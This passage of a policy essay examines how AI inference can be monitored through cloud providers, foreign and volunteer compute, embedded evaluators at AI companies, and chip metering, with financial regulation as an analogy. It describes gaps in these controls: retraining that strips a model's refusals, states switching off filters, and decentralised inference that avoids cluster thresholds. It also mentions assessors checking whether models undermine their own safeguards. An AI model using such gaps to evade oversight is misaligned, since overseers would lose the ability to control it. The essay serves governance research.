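Anthropic's attack on weakened AES took very roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP. At the speed Heim and colleagues assume for training runs, a server with eight H100 chips would need about 135 days to do this, and finishing in 60 hours would take about 430 chips. Few people own that many, so most would have to rent them, and a compute provider would then at least have the rental record. Ord's argument therefore also helps the case for monitoring, because high running costs push heavy users of open models back towards the cloud.

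Ord's argument has weakened since he made it in February 2025. He was exploring a future in which training stayed near the level of GPT-4 and inference supplied most of the progress. Training runs have since grown well past that level and open models have improved, so a downloaded model now comes with much more capability that someone else has paid for. Small models have also become more useful. The teams of Qwen agents that beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks at equal cost used a 27-billion-parameter model, which fits on one data-centre chip or, with its numbers stored less precisely, on a good gaming card. A person who needs only a few good answers can afford heavy inference on each one, as Ord later pointed out, and a government can buy its own chips.

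### Foreign providers and volunteer networks

In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's known large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. The data covered only a minority of AI chips, so the true shares could be quite different. American rules reach beyond American territory because American companies run many data centres abroad. But the November 2026 chip rule, for instance, limits only what Chinese companies can rent. It does not restrict customers of any nationality from buying tokens from a Chinese company.

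Ansari describes an inference request that a user sends from one country to a company based in a second, which runs it in a third on chips from a fourth. For training, these are more often the same country. Countries without large data centres have little say over training anywhere, so they may only be able to enforce rules on services sold to their residents. But residents who dislike those rules can often buy from a provider abroad.

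A decentralised network has no provider to regulate. In Petals, an open-source system, each volunteer's computer holds a few layers of a model and a request passes through the computers in turn, so no volunteer sees the whole job. The system is slow because every token has to travel across the internet between machines. The developers have advertised up to six tokens a second on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. At that speed, a single stream would take more than five years to produce a billion tokens. Running several streams at once would help, but volunteer networks are probably the smallest of the four gaps today.

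Computers outside the monitored clouds could become more important for inference. Ansari expects newer model designs to need less traffic between machines, and Ord notes that inference is much easier to spread over many sites than training. Someone who wants thousands of independent attempts can run a complete copy of a small model on each machine, without splitting it.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines how developers could arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring during training. It recommends countering this with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds on a cluster's memory and computing power. Chip tracking and forensic accounting should work about as well for inference, because neither depends on what the chips are doing. Cluster thresholds wouldn't work as well, because independent attempts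 don't need a cluster.

### Which adversaries the controls stop

Ansari rated 20 methods: the six monitoring methods described earlier, seven ways of verifying what a provider is running, and seven controls such as output filters, rate limits and account suspension.

| Adversary's resources | Adequate against a user of someone else's service | Adequate against an organisation that deploys the model |
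|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High (a state) | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Ansari explains the first column by saying that companies designed several of these controls to stop casual misuse. The bottom right cell is empty because nearly every control relies on a cooperative platform, and a state that runs models in its own data centres controls the platform. It can switch off the filters and report whatever usage it likes. Ansari credits attested hardware, cryptographic signatures on the commands an agent issues, and rate limits with some value even there, but seems to give rate limits too much credit. Ansari reasons that a state would still have to go through someone else's platform to operate at commercial scale, but a state attacking a foreign cipher does not need customers.

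The analysis also includes people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Earlier research showed that retraining can disable a model's trained refusals. Retraining doesn't disable a separate filter, a limit on each account or the power to suspend a customer if the provider runs them, but someone who runs the retrained model at home controls any such safeguards too.

Ansari's count of 13 out of 20 applies to a low-skilled person who misuses a commercial service. The ratings are based on the practices of commercial providers and treat models on private machines as a limit on coverage, without rating them separately. Most of the 13 no longer hold if the same person downloads a model. The count also does not mean that the controls stop 65 percent of misuse, because it is a share of methods, some of which overlap.

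### What finance does about its own gaps

Financial monitoring has similar gaps. Cash leaves no record until somebody banks it. In hawala, an informal way of sending money, a customer pays a broker in one city, the broker messages a partner in another, and the partner pays the recipient. No bank handles the customer's transfer. The two brokers settle later, perhaps by overcharging each other for goods. Owners of cryptocurrency can keep it in a wallet that no company runs.

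The main international response is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. It publishes 40 recommendations covering customer checks, suspicious transaction reports, the licensing of money-transfer brokers and, since 2019, cryptocurrency exchanges. It has 40 members, and regional partner bodies bring the total to more than 200 countries and territories. Officials from other countries carry out "mutual evaluations" of each one, grading its laws and how well they work in practice. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but it puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and calls for measures against the few on its "black list", which includes North Korea and Iran.

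The lists work mostly through private banks, which check customers from a listed country more strictly or avoid them. A 2021 IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. A study of payment data by Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect. Payments to grey-listed countries fell by up to 10 percent, and payments from them did not change. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime.

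The FATF has been much better at spreading rules than at getting laundered money seized. In 2022 it reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012. But it rated 97 percent of the countries it had assessed as low or moderate in effectiveness at getting private firms to prevent laundering. The most quoted estimate, which the UN's drugs and crime office published in 2011, is that governments seize about 0.2 percent of laundered money. That estimate is old and very uncertain, but nobody puts the share anywhere near half.

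An AI version of the FATF could probably spread rules too, if it had something to withhold. Grey-listing hurts because countries need foreign banks, and for now most countries similarly need advanced chips that only a few companies design and make. A country whose providers didn't identify heavy users could face slower export licences. That pressure weakens as China makes more of its own chips. China belongs to the FATF, and an AI body without China would leave out what is probably the world's second-largest stock of AI computing.

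Launderers also eventually want to spend their cash on something like a house, which gives a bank or a lawyer a chance to ask questions. AI users don't face this check when they recover an encryption key, for example, because the key works immediately without passing through any institution.

### Assessors inside the AI companies

An AI company's use of its own models may be the most important of the four gaps. The company has its strongest models before anyone else, pays no bill that an auditor could check and has no customer to report. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on serving customers. The rest went to research, including training and experiments, so it is an upper limit on spending on internal inference, and the estimate is now dated.

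Recent evidence suggests that internal use has grown. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that the evidence mostly concerned spending and that OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged its own results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it.

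American regulators station resident examiners at the largest banks, with offices in the building and a legal right to see the books. Anthropic compared its new arrangement with METR to this system in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's team has "employee-like access". Its six members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

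METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much redaction can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic since August, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including how much staff used AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. For this project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" but left METR free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing but can't check the reasoning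 that depends on it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The October terms came after this criticism but don't resolve the problem of access, which a bank can't withdraw from its examiners.

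Resident examiners with legal powers also miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office while about 65 examiners from one regulator were stationed at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the examiners had failed to follow up on reports that the traders were breaking risk limits.

OpenAI's arrangement gives outsiders less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations, each with its own task and only the access that task needs. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest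 reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions limit its conclusions.

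Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best reason to have such people inside: some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before an outside tester would normally see it. But the published tasks at both companies cover how models behave and how well the company controls them, not how much inference the company runs internally or what employees use it for. An assessor with broad access might hear about a project like the HAWK attack in conversation, but one with access only to a company's alignment tests probably wouldn't. Checking an internal usage log against the company's chip records would be a small addition to the work embedded assessors already do.

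### Counting on the chip

A meter built into the chip would work wherever the chip was, including places with no provider. Besides the H100's existing counters, Ansari examines two new designs. In one, the small security blocks described earlier would also switch off essential circuits when a licence ran out. In the other, a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case would check every instruction and all data passing in and out, so it could count operations without double-counting. This design is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

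Neither design exists as a working prototype. Ansari cites a timetable from Aarne and colleagues of five and a half to eight years, so if chip companies began now, the meters would be in service between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips sold before then would stay unmetered. Ansari also warns that the time to act is limited, because such a requirement is practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

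Metering would also help less with inference than with training. An eight-chip server running constantly does as much computing as the AES attack used about every 135 days. A chip meter with a threshold low enough to catch the attack would flag every busy server within five months, while one set at training scale would miss the attack. To be useful, the meter would have to record whose job the chip was running, and on a privately owned server only the owner knows that.

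Governments can look for hidden data centres without access to the chips, by checking electricity use or detecting waste heat with infrared cameras. The 430 H100s that could finish the AES job in 60 hours would draw about 0.3 megawatts, compared with about 42 megawatts for the 60,000 in Heim and colleagues' frontier training run. Heat and power use might reveal the training run, but any small data centre or a factory could also draw 0.3 megawatts.

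A register of who owns advanced chips could be set up much sooner than meters. Manufacturers and dealers could report large sales and resales, as car dealers report large cash payments, and an inspector could then ask the owner of 430 chips what they are for. The register would still miss gaming cards, chips that a government makes for itself, and anyone whose computing job is small enough to finish on a desktop computer.
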